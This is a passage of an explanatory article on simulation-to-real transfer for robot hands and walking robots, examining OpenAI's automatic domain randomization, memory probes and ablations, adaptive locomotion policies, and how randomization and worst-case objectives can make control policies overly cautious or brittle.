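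In those runs, cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while sensors inside it reported the angles of its faces. When the same policy relied on cameras for the face angles too, it averaged 12.8 successes, completed half of the scramble in two runs out of 10 and never completed all of it. The success rates of 60% and 20% in OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand*, are for the cube with sensors.

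### How much did the wider ranges contribute?

Akkaya and colleagues conclude that higher entropy goes with much better transfer. Their table shows this pattern, but the method itself produces part of it. The algorithm widens a range only when the policy is already doing well, so high entropy also indicates a skilled policy. The large snapshot had wider ranges than the small one, but its policy had also trained more than 20 times as long.

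The best policies are even harder to interpret. The four policies in the upper part of the table trained with a quarter of OpenAI's usual computing power, while the XL and XXL policies trained at larger scale and for longer. For the Rubik's cube, the best policies trained for months and built up about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and engineers changed the network, the simulator and the training settings during that time. On that task, the XL and XXL policies had almost the same entropy, 0.467 and 0.479, but averaged 17.8 and 26.8 successes. If that difference isn't chance, something other than the width of the ranges caused it.

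Comparing the 32.0 successes on the block with the 18.8 from 2018 reveals little about the training, because the hand had also changed. Akkaya and colleagues had since rebuilt parts of it, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips. When they ran the 2018 policy on the rebuilt hand, it averaged only 4.0 successes. Hardware changes of this kind can apparently affect the score as much as a new training method.

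The fairest comparison on the block task is between the policy trained on manual ranges and the large automatic policy, because both had the same network, settings, computing power and training time. On the real hand, the manual policy scored 2.7 and the automatic policy 13.3. Five of the 10 automatic runs beat the best manual run, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes against 40.5, but that test used the manual ranges it had trained on.

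This comparison used only one trained policy of each kind, so one training run may simply have gone better than the other. The manual ranges also dated from 2018, when engineers had spent months tuning them for an earlier version of the hand, and nobody retuned them for the new one. The result therefore shows that the algorithm worked on a changed robot and the old ranges did not, but it doesn't show that the algorithm beats newly tuned ranges.

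On the Rubik's cube, the equivalent comparison gave an average of 3.8 successes with automatic ranges and 1.8 with manual ones. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.4, so the difference could be chance, and neither policy ever completed half of the scramble. OpenAI's most famous result therefore depends on policies that had far more training, and there is no manual policy to compare them with.

Better evidence comes from *DeXtreme* (2022), in which Handa, Allshire and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a cheaper four-fingered hand to turn a cube, using either automatic ranges or manual ranges tuned for their own system. They tested each policy on three days, with 10 runs a day. The automatic policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes, and the manual one 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0, so the automatic policy did better on its worst day than the manual one did on its best.

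The training times differed here too, at about 60 hours for the automatic policy and 32 for the manual one, but the manual policy had stopped improving by then, so more time would probably not have closed the gap. The algorithm had also widened the ranges well beyond the engineers' starting guesses. The range for the cube's friction, for example, grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.6 times the normal value. Handa and colleagues saw the manual policy get stuck with the cube in positions that the automatic policy could get out of. These results support automatic ranges as a method, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the width of the ranges and how much from their gradual growth.

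For the cameras, Akkaya and colleagues trained a separate network on simulated images to estimate the position of the Rubik's cube. Without randomization, its error in orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. The error on real images fell to 7.8 degrees with randomization ranges set by hand, and to 7.5 degrees with ranges set automatically and about the same training time. Randomization was essential here, but the way the ranges were set hardly mattered.

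A more accurate simulator also helped, although OpenAI wrote that automatic randomization freed its engineers from needing an accurate model of the real world. In a test with a simplified cube that had only two moving faces, a policy trained in the older simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand, and one trained in a better-calibrated simulator averaged 14.3. That relative gain is about as large as any that wider randomization ranges produced in a fair comparison, except for the gain on the block.

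### Robot hands in 2025 and 2026

Engineers still use automatic domain randomization. *ADEPT* (2026) widens the ranges for mass and friction when the policy's success rate passes a threshold, and *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses NVIDIA's version as a benchmark for new exploration methods. *HORIZON* (2026) adds a way to restore an earlier version of the policy when a wider range proves too hard.

Many projects now measure the robot first and randomize only what they couldn't measure well. *Ego2Real* (2026), which trains two hands to work together, first fits the simulator to the hardware and then varies the remaining mismatch, such as delays and small joint offsets. Choosing the range for each randomized property is still largely guesswork. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that randomization clearly improved transfer, but leaves the choice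 of ranges to future work.

Transfer sometimes works with less variety than the engineers intended. For *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a low-cost hand, a software error kept the cube's friction and mass constant in training. The policy still worked on the real hand after small adjustments to the cable settings and resting pose. Training did vary other properties, including fingertip friction, which may have provided much of the same benefit.

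Policies for other robot hands still transfer poorly from simulation to real hardware. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the best policy for turning a cube averaged only 2.0 over 10 runs on a real LEAP hand, another low-cost model. This was far below its results in simulation, even though the engineers had measured the hardware and randomized the simulator. A policy trained on several kinds of hand did worse than one trained on the LEAP hand alone. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) used the same hand and also randomized the cube's mass and friction, but the cube sometimes got wedged between the fingers and the palm, and the policy stalled.

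Randomized simulation is no longer the only way to teach a hand such skills. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINGR*, trained a hand on 435 turns of a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube that a person had performed by remote control. The hand completed 297 of 300 test turns and solved all 10 scrambled cubes, in a little over two minutes on average. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the cube was simpler and carried markers for the cameras, and the robot put it down on a table to change its grip in nine of the 10 solves. *Physical AI* describes a common middle way for robots that work from camera images, which is to train them on simulated and real data together.

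Much current work uses *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested which kinds of randomization help them, in more than 10,000 real-world attempts at five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell. They trained the models to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real data. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates on the real robot were:

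| Randomized in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying positions helped more than varying appearance. This ranking depends partly on how widely Jin and colleagues varied each factor, because a 5 cm change in table height and a new wallpaper can't be measured on the same scale. But combining the factors clearly helped, and three of them account for most of the gain.

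Changing the camera position or the background at every frame instead of once per episode also helped. Average success rose from 20.8% to 26.7% for the camera and from 15.4% to 21.0% for the background. Jin and colleagues think constant change teaches the model to ignore the scenery and attend to the objects.

In a last experiment, they modified the model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Even training in a simulator with no randomization raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and training in a randomized simulator raised it to 42.8%.

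## Does the robot hand work out which world it is in?

The hand roughly works out which world it is in, at least in simulation. There, OpenAI's recurrent policy flips a cube faster as a run goes on, slows down when researchers erase its memory, and keeps a rough record of the cube's size. There is much less evidence from the physical hand, and neither of OpenAI's papers reports a movement that the hand made only to learn something.

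No single test can show whether the hand works out which world it is in, because it could cope with varied cubes without adapting to any of them. It could hedge by using one cautious grip for every cube, or it could follow a fixed rule that uses memory but estimates nothing, like the rule that stabilized two opposite systems in the earlier example.

### Taking the memory away

In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three versions of their block-turning policy, all with full randomization. Their method trains two networks: the policy, and a value network that predicts future reward and has no role once training is over. They gave memory to both networks, to the value network alone, or to neither. Each policy then had 10 runs on the physical hand:

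| Networks with memory | Mean successes | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and value network | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| Value network only | 4.7 | 3.5 | 15 |
| Neither | 4.6 | 3 | 15 |

Memory in the value network made almost no difference, so it did not improve training enough for the finished policy to do without memory. When the policy had none, the hand often got stuck and ran out of time. A memoryless policy has no record of its last attempt, so if the block settles back into the same position, the policy is no more likely than before to try something else.

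Turning a block doesn't in itself require memory. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same performance in simulation. Memory became useful only when conditions varied, as we would expect if the policy uses it to adapt.

But besides the hidden physics, this control also removed the sensor noise, the delays and the moments when the tracking system loses a marker. Memory helps with the other three even if the policy never identifies the physics. For example, a policy that remembers several noisy position readings can average them to locate the block more accurately.

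Another weakness of the robot results is that the three policies ran at different times, and the hand changed with wear and repairs. Such changes can matter a lot, because when the same policy later ran on the rebuilt hand, its performance dropped by more than the drop from removing memory. In simulation, where nothing wears out, the policy with memory also did best, although that comparison used only one training run per version.

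### Disturbing the hand in the middle of a run

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy adapts within a run. If it learns about its cube as it goes, it should speed up, then slow down again when it loses that information or the information becomes outdated. They used 10,000 simulated runs in which the hand only had to flip a Rubik's cube, up to 50 times.

The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip and settled at about 4 seconds. The hand was also much more likely to fail early in a run than later.

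For these averages, Akkaya and colleagues counted only the runs that reached all 50 flips, so the average for each flip covers the same set of worlds. Otherwise, the average time could fall simply because hands with harder cubes dropped them. Suppose half of 100 hands have easy cubes and take 4 seconds per flip, and the other half have hard cubes and take 6. The average for the first flip is 5 seconds. If 40 of the hands with hard cubes drop them before the 20th flip, the average for that flip is 4.3 seconds, although no hand has become faster. The drawback of counting only completed runs is that the averages exclude every run in which the hand failed before the 50th flip.

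Some of the 1.6 seconds is due to the cube's position rather than to learning. Each run starts with the cube in a random position, and after a few flips it usually lies where the fingers can handle it well. To separate this effect from learning, Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the runs in one of three ways after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

In some runs the researchers erased the policy's memory and left the cube, the hand and the physics as they were. The next flip took significantly longer, and then flip times came down again. Because only the memory had changed, the slowdown is direct evidence that the policy uses something stored there. But the slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a run, and the failure rate stayed close to zero, so much of the early improvement probably comes from the cube being in a better position.

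Erasing the memory removes more than information about physics. In a separate analysis, Akkaya and colleagues found groups of memory units that became active together during particular movements, such as flipping the cube back toward the palm. A policy with an empty memory may therefore lose time because it has lost track of its own movement. The researchers erased the memory just after a completed flip, when there was probably little to keep track of, but the test can't rule out this explanation.

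In other runs, Akkaya and colleagues kept the memory but drew new values for all the randomized physics. The next flips again took longer, and the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. They think the policy was still moving in ways that suited the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information, which would be strong evidence that the memory holds something specific to the current world.

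A simpler explanation, though, is that the hand's grip at that moment also suited the old cube, and a cube that suddenly becomes bigger or more slippery might fall out of any hand. Changing the physics and erasing the memory at the same moment would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers made these changes only in separate runs.

The third disturbance disabled a random joint of the hand. For comparison, Akkaya and colleagues also ran hands that had a disabled joint from the start. Those hands kept getting faster and failing less often over all 50 flips. When the joint was disabled in the middle of a run, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the hand never quite caught up with those that had started with a disabled joint.

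They suggest that the policy's memory may have settled on an intact hand and become hard to change, or that the policy may have had too little experience with the broken joint, since it was at least 10 flips behind the hands with a joint disabled from the start. Comparing the two groups after equal numbers of flips with a broken joint would help decide between these explanations. Even the hands with a joint disabled from the start never did as well as intact ones, but that could be because of a physical limit rather than a failure to adapt.

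The failure rates are weaker evidence than the times, because they include the runs that ended early. Runs with difficult cubes tend to fail first, leaving the easier ones, so the failure rate would fall as the runs went on even if no policy adapted. This effect can't explain the jumps after a disturbance, but it could explain part of the recovery that follows.

All of these measurements come from simulation. Akkaya and colleagues also tested the physical hand by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and face turns each time, although its training had included none of these disturbances. The team didn't count successes, and a policy that hedges well might have done the same.

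Akkaya and colleagues also noticed that the physical hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a run, or after getting stuck on a face turn for a while. They suspect that in both cases the policy's memory held too little information about how the cube moves. After several seconds of being stuck with a cube that barely moves, the policy may have lost the information it gathered during earlier flips. But a stuck hand may also have a bad grip, and they didn't measure how often these drops happened.

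### Reading the memory

Both OpenAI teams also examined the policy's memory directly by training a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the memory as input and predicts whether a hidden property of the world, such as the cube's size, is above or below average. Random guessing would be right half the time. The policy never receives the true value, and its training doesn't reward it for recording one.

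In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the network's memory after five seconds to predict whether the block was bigger or smaller than average, and they were right in 80% of cases. The memory was quite sensitive to size, since the blocks varied by only 5% either way. Akkaya and colleagues probed for the cube's size, its mass, gravity and the time between decisions. At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, accuracy for size rose above 80%, but for mass it stayed between 50% and 60%.

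The memory holds more information about the Rubik's cube's size than its mass, even though the mass varied more than fourfold, from 36 to 158 grams, and the edge only from 49 to 66 mm. Akkaya and colleagues think the memory records what the task requires, since size affects a face turn more than weight does. In support of this, they found more information about mass in the memory of the block-turning policy, which tosses the block around, so mass matters more. Size may also be easier to infer, because the policy observes the positions of the cube and the fingertips, which depend on size, but has no sensors for weight or pressure.

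To see how precise the record of size was, they divided the range into eight equal parts and had a probe assign a probability to each. With no information, all eight are equally likely, an uncertainty of 3 bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and eventually leveled off at 2 bits. Losing one bit is like learning which half of the range the size is in, so the probe could narrow a range of about 17 mm to the equivalent of about 9 mm.

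Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. But the probe's results could also stop improving because the observations are noisy, the network can't store more, or the probe can't extract more. The measure also reflects the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy.

They then compared block-turning policies that had trained with narrower and wider ranges, measured by the entropy described earlier. They probed each memory for the block's size after 4.8 seconds:

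| Policy | Entropy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.88 | 68% |
| Medium | −0.14 | 75% |
| Large | 0.13 | 79% |
| XL | 0.31 | 83% |

The trend is clear and is what we would expect if varied training teaches a policy to identify its world. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, as in the tests on the physical hand. The paper doesn't state whether all four tests used the same range of sizes. If each policy was tested on its own training range, the wider ranges would have included more extreme blocks, which are easier to tell apart. Very wide ranges weren't necessary, since tests of the 2018 policy reached 80% accuracy with a narrow range of sizes set by hand.

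A probe also can't show that the policy uses the information it detects. The fingertips stay farther apart around a large cube, and a recurrent network can retain traces of such observations whether or not they affect its actions. Even an untrained network might retain them, so probing one would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes without training the policy.

A more direct test would change only the memory's record of the cube's size and check whether the fingers then move as they would for a cube of the new size. Wiping the memory is a crude version of this test because it changes everything at once. The probes show that the memory contains information about the physics, and the wipes show that the memory's contents affect performance. The information about physics probably accounts for part of that effect, but neither experiment isolates it.

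### Did the hand experiment?

A policy can identify its world without experimenting, because each flip shows how the cube slides and how far the fingers have to reach. Akkaya and colleagues describe no movement made only to gather information. The closest behavior is that when the hand gets stuck on a face turn, it often changes its grip and tries the turn another way. If the whole cube slips instead of one face turning, the hand regrips and tries again, and if it turns the wrong face, it usually turns that face back before continuing. All of these movements serve the current target, though the policy may also learn from them.

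The training did allow the policy to benefit from experiments. Its memory lasts for up to 50 targets, and a reward 40 seconds away still has over a third of its value after discounting. At about 4 seconds per flip, the policy could take a second to test the cube and benefit over the next 10 flips. But ordinary handling, unlike the slow grip in the earlier example, already reveals a good deal within five seconds, so a separate test would add less.

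The hand could still be making small exploratory movements that nobody has noticed. To find them, researchers could copy its memory from late in one run into the start of another with the same cube. Movements that serve only to learn about the cube should then become rarer.

### Robots designed to adapt

OpenAI relied on the task's reward to shape what the policy remembers. Other engineers have built adaptation into the system's design, which makes it easier to check whether the policy uses its estimate of the conditions.

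In 2021, Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to estimate the conditions it is walking in. In simulation, one network compresses 17 numbers describing the load, friction, motor strength and ground height into eight, which the walking policy receives. The physical robot can't measure most of these conditions, so a second network learns to reproduce the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. This works because the conditions affect how a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one. On the robot, this second network updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy picks movements 100 times a second.

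Because the estimator is a separate part, Kumar and colleagues could switch it off. When they did, the success rate in simulation fell from 73.5% to 52.1%, below that of the policy trained without such information. The walking policy therefore depends on the estimate, which the probes couldn't show for OpenAI's hand. On the physical robot, the policy without the estimator rarely fell but stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kg. With the estimator, the robot carried up to 12 kg, about its own weight, with a high success rate.

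The estimate doesn't have to describe the world correctly for the robot to walk. When the estimator was trained to predict the physical values themselves, the success rate was only 56.5%. Different combinations of conditions can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so it may be impossible to tell them apart, and the robot doesn't need to in order to walk. Similarly, the memory of OpenAI's hand may support good movements without containing an accurate description of the cube.

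Kumar and colleagues left no time for separate experiments, because a robot on rocks has to adjust within a fraction of a second and a few falls could damage it. In their simulated test, conditions changed about once a second on average. A competing method that improved its estimate of these conditions through practice in the test environment used 40,000 samples and succeeded only 41.7% of the time, because it adapted too slowly.

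They also tried a single network that receives the recent history and has to learn by itself how to use it. In simulation, this produced unnatural gaits and poor performance. OpenAI's approach of leaving adaptation to the network evidently doesn't work for every robot and training setup.

In their box-pushing tests, Iannotta and colleagues compared three ways of training an estimator. The first estimator learns to predict the true physical values, the second learns to produce information that helps predict the next movement of the box, and the third learns only from the policy's own training objective. The third is the closest to OpenAI's approach. With three training runs per method, the average success rates on the physical arm were:

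| Policy | Mass and friction hidden | Balance hidden too |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator predicts physical values | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator helps predict movement | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator learns from the policy's objective | 78% | 31% |

On the easier problem, the estimator that learned from the policy's objective matched the best estimator. On the harder one, its average was low mainly because one of its three training runs failed to produce a competent policy, even in simulation. Its best policy succeeded in 63% of trials, more than any other policy on that problem. A policy can therefore learn to adapt from the task alone, but in this experiment it did so less reliably.

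In Iannotta and colleagues' tests on the physical arm, two of the three policies with an estimator earned less reward than the memoryless policy when the balance was hidden. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that policies with an estimator beat the memoryless one in all settings.

The idea of predicting movement came from *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022), in which a robot arm slid unfamiliar objects to targets beyond its reach. The arm can't correct a mistake after it lets go of an object, so it needs to predict how far the object will slide. The system makes this prediction from a handful of earlier slides of the same object. It got the object within 5 cm of the target in 57.1% of attempts, compared with 42.6% for a standard domain-randomization method.

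The earlier slides served as experiments, but Evans and colleagues had built the system to use a few interactions with each new object. The result shows that such tests are useful, but not that training would lead a policy to carry them out.

### Learning from a fall

The walking robot of Kumar and colleagues remembers only half a second, which is too short to learn from a fall. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a walking policy with a much longer memory, trained in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. As in other meta-reinforcement learning, memory lasts across the trials of an episode, so the policy can use a fall in one trial to walk better in the next. It is trained to raise the total reward over all the trials. DeepMind had earlier trained its game-playing agent AdA in a similar way.

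They then tested the policy in simulation on 10 models of real robots that it hadn't trained on. The score is the distance covered toward a random goal, as a share of the whole distance. The table also shows the scores for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles that is very hard to balance:

| Policy | Average of 10 robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
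| Given the robot's build, but with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Same training, with a simpler recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the robot in question | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two rows come from the same policy with the same weights, so the improvement must come from the five seconds of practice. Most of the robots had little left to gain, but TRON1 fell in its early trials and gradually learned to stay up. When Liu and colleagues made the conditions harder by doubling the training ranges, robots of all four body types stayed up longer with more time to practice.

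Memory and varied training don't guarantee that a policy will adapt, because the network must also be able to learn to use its memory. The simpler recurrent network had memory and varied training, and it still did worse than a policy that remembered only 64 steps, a little over a second, but received a description of the robot's build. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing power as training a policy for a single robot.

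Liu and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity while it controlled four different humanoid robots. The activity was similar for all four in the first second but had separated into distinct groups by five seconds. Like OpenAI's probes, this shows that the network contains information about the body it controls, but doesn't by itself show that the network uses that information.

In tests on physical robots, the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. It tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two to three seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds and then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The training had included neither kind of damage. In another test, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked stably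 in its third. Liu and colleagues don't report how often such recoveries succeed, so these examples don't show how reliable the policy is.

LocoFormer could benefit from experimenting, because it keeps its memory after a fall and later trials count toward its reward. But its falls look like failed attempts to walk, and Liu and colleagues report no movement that served only to test the body. Such tests would be hard to recognize in a walking robot, since almost any step forward also reveals how its legs respond.

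## When does randomization make a policy too cautious?

Randomization makes a policy too cautious when training gives heavy weight to conditions the machine will rarely meet and the policy can't tell them from ordinary ones. The machine then gives up speed or accuracy on every run for protection it seldom needs. It is hard to tell how common this is, because researchers use "conservative" to mean three different things and usually measure only one of them.

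People who call a policy "too cautious" may mean that it earns lower reward during training, that it has lower nominal performance (performance under the single set of conditions the designer thinks most likely), or that it behaves in a visibly careful way, such as by moving slowly or stiffly. These don't always occur together. A policy that trains in harder worlds will usually earn less there, even if it is as good as any other under normal conditions. A robot can have low nominal performance because it is clumsy rather than careful. And careful behavior can be the best way to do a task, as when DeepMind's XLand agents avoid disturbing an arrangement that is earning them reward.

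### What the studies measured

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated four-rotor drone. One policy always practiced with the same drone. For the other, they randomly changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times every 10 episodes, keeping each within 10% of its normal value. The randomized policy earned an average reward of 398 during training, compared with 428 for the fixed one. In 1,000 test episodes with randomized drones, the randomized policy averaged 643 and the fixed one 440.

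Haridevan and colleagues write that the randomized policy learned more conservatively, but their evidence is weak. The 30-point gap in training scores is small compared with the spread of each policy's scores, about 130 points, and the two policies were trained in different worlds. Training scores also include the mistakes a policy makes while learning, which is probably why the randomized policy later scored so much higher in the same kind of world. The paper reports no test with the normal drone, so the randomized policy may perform no worse there.

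Nominal performance was the measure in Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, with three widths of training range. They then commanded each policy to walk forward at 0.8 m/s in a second simulator, set to the best available estimates of the robot's properties:

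| Training range | Friction and mass | Longest delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Middle | ±40% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Going from the middle range to the wide one raised the error by about a third. Cha and colleagues attribute this to conservative behavior but report no measurements of that behavior, such as stride length or stiffness. Caution also can't explain why the narrow range did worst. A more likely reason is that the test used a different simulator from training, so even the "nominal" test required some transfer, and the narrow range prepared the policy least for it. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the range.

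The exact sizes of these errors are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports that policies trained with the middle range averaged 0.42 m/s under nominal conditions when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, a shortfall of 0.38 m/s. The table gives a smaller root-mean-square error for these policies, but that error can't be smaller than the average shortfall, so the two results can't describe the same runs.

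Xie, Da and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of careful behavior in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), where they taught the four-legged robot Laikago to trot. Without randomization, its top speed was 1.1 m/s. With randomized masses, inertia, motor stiffness and delays, it was 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The lower speed is also a loss of nominal performance for anyone who needs a fast robot.

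None of these experiments shows whether the randomized policies are slow because they are cautious or because they need more training. Randomization slows learning, by a factor of about 30 for OpenAI's block-turning hand, so a randomized policy may be less skilled than an ordinary one trained for just as long. Longer training would help to distinguish the two explanations. An undertrained policy should catch up with the ordinary one, but a cautious policy should stay slow because its training rewards slowness.

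### How the objective sets the degree of caution

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average return, so any caution comes from the rewards and the mix of conditions, as in the earlier example of a hand gripping cubes. Designers can also build in caution by combining the returns from different conditions in some way other than averaging.

Suppose a delivery robot has four gaits and can't tell what kind of floor it is on. The floor is dry 90% of the time, wet 8% of the time and icy 2% of the time. The returns in this table are invented, and the last four columns score each gait by a different objective, with the best score in bold:

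| Gait | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average | Worst tenth | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 10 | 0 | **90.8** | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| Walk | 75 | 40 | 15 | 71.0 | 35 | 15 | **25** |
| Short steps | 60 | 60 | 20 | 59.2 | **52** | 20 | 40 |
| Shuffle | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 | 40 | **40** | 60 |

By the average, running is best. It often fails on wet and icy floors, but those are rare.

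The "worst tenth" column gives the average return over the 10% of cases in which a gait does worst, called the *conditional value at risk*. Those cases are the wet and icy floors, weighted 80% and 20%. Short steps score $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 52$, more than any other gait.

Under the worst-case objective, a gait's score is the lowest reward it earns on any floor, however rare that floor is. This favors shuffling, which earns 40 on every floor.

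*Regret* is how much a policy $\pi$ loses in a given world $\xi$ compared with the best policy for that world:

$$R(\pi, \xi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi)$$

Walking minimizes the largest regret, because it is never more than 25 points behind the best gait for the floor. Shuffling has the largest regret, because it scores 60 points below the best gait on every dry floor. Regret therefore penalizes excessive caution as well as recklessness. Chen and colleagues bound the sim-to-real gap, which in their work is the regret in the real world.

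Worst-case return and regret also differ in how they treat conditions that no policy can handle. If we add a floor so slippery that every gait earns 0, all four gaits have a worst case of 0, and we can no longer rank them by worst-case return. Their regret on that floor is also 0, so walking still has the smallest maximum regret. An engineer who trains for the worst case therefore has to be much more careful about including such conditions than one who minimizes regret.

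The mix of training conditions can matter as much as the objective. Suppose the engineer doesn't know how common each floor is and trains on 50% dry, 40% wet and 10% icy floors. The averages are 54 for running, 55 for walking, 56 for short steps and 40 for shuffling, so training for the average leads to short steps. On the real mix of floors, short steps average 59.2, while running would average 90.8. Drawing each quantity evenly from a wide range can easily cause this problem because extreme values occur in training as often as normal ones.

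### Training for the worst cases

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained policies for the worst tenth of cases. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulated worlds and runs the policy once in each. It discards the 216 runs with the highest returns and updates the policy on the other 24. In the early rounds it uses all the runs, because training only on the worst ones from the start was unstable.

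The algorithm only approximates the worst-tenth objective. It ranks single runs instead of worlds, so a run in an easy world can end up among the worst 24 through bad luck.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward without falling. Ordinary policies trained with one torso mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on the worst tenth of its runs, with masses that varied around a middle value, hopped well at almost every mass they tried, with almost no loss of performance at any of them. In another comparison, they also varied friction, damping and inertia. Training on smaller and smaller shares of the worst runs made performance more even across worlds and lowered the average only slightly.

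Robustness sacrificed little performance here, possibly because one way of hopping suits all of these robots. The delivery robot faces a trade-off only because no gait is good on every floor. If one behavior is close to the best everywhere, all four objectives will favor something like it, and randomization will reduce performance only slightly once the policy has learned that behavior.

Training for the single worst case is harder, because a continuous range contains infinitely many worlds. A common substitute is to train a second network, the *adversary*, which disturbs the agent and gains whatever reward the agent loses. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) explain how this can fail in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. If the adversary is a wind that always blows from the north, a robot walking east can learn to lean north, and may then fall when the wind stops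 or changes direction. If each episode instead uses one of several adversaries, the robot has to prepare for wind from either side and walk carefully.

They compared these methods on another version of the hopping robot, with mass and friction varied by up to 30%. Over ten training runs per method, the mean return was 1,182 with no disturbance in training, 1,094 with one adversary and 2,039 with three. Domain randomization reached 2,662, although it had the advantage of training on exactly the test conditions. Training against a single adversary didn't produce a robust policy, even though a worst-case objective may be the most cautious in theory.

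### When randomization makes a policy brittle

Randomization can also have the opposite effect from caution. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with mass between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard value and friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times. They then tested it over the same ranges, and again with new combinations in which friction differed between parts of the body:

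| Training | Same ranges | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 5,659 | 5,592 |
| Domain randomization | 3,864 | 3,656 |
| Five adversaries | 6,323 | 6,406 |

The randomized policy ran much better than the others at low friction and much worse over the rest of the range. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, it had exploited one part of the range at the expense of the others. Maximizing an average allows this, since a large gain in some worlds can make up for losses elsewhere. When they changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard value, domain randomization gave the most robust policy of any method.

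But the averaged objective can't be the whole explanation. The policy trained without randomization had a much higher average over the same range, so a policy that maximized the average would have scored at least as high. Training must have settled on a poor solution, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimization difficulties were partly to blame. The policy trained without randomization did better even though the first friction range left out the standard value, so it was tested there on friction values it had never trained on.

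A simple check, then, is to test an ordinary policy on the randomized training range. If it beats the randomized policy there, the training has failed, and making the objective more or less cautious may not be the right fix.

### Is randomization necessary?

Xie and colleagues doubt that every walking robot needs randomized dynamics. They got policies trained without randomization to trot and pace (moving both legs on the same side together) directly on the physical Laikago, where other researchers had found that such policies failed. The physical robot stayed upright with an extra load of 10 kg when trotting and 8 kg when pacing. It also tolerated delays of up to 16 milliseconds, though its own delay is usually under 4 milliseconds.

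They attribute the difference to two design choices. The policy receives an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier policies didn't have. The motors also pull only softly toward the joint angles that the policy requests, so a foot that lands early or late meets less resistance. When Xie and colleagues removed the velocity estimate or made the motors stiff, the policies failed on the physical robot, and randomization didn't rescue them. For pacing, the averages over three training runs in simulation were:

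| Pacing policy | Largest extra load | Longest delay | Strongest sideways push | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, no randomization | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Succeeded |
| No velocity, no randomization | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| No velocity, randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |

Randomization made the robot far more tolerant of delay, which it hardly needed, and less tolerant of pushes. It also halved the load the robot could carry, although mass was one of the randomized quantities. The policy lacked a velocity estimate, and randomization doesn't supply one. Randomization can even make things worse for a memoryless policy like this one, because it adds more properties that the policy can't observe.

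Randomization did help when the researchers aimed it at one problem. They trained another policy with the original design, randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds. It tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds, compared with 17 for the policy trained without randomization.

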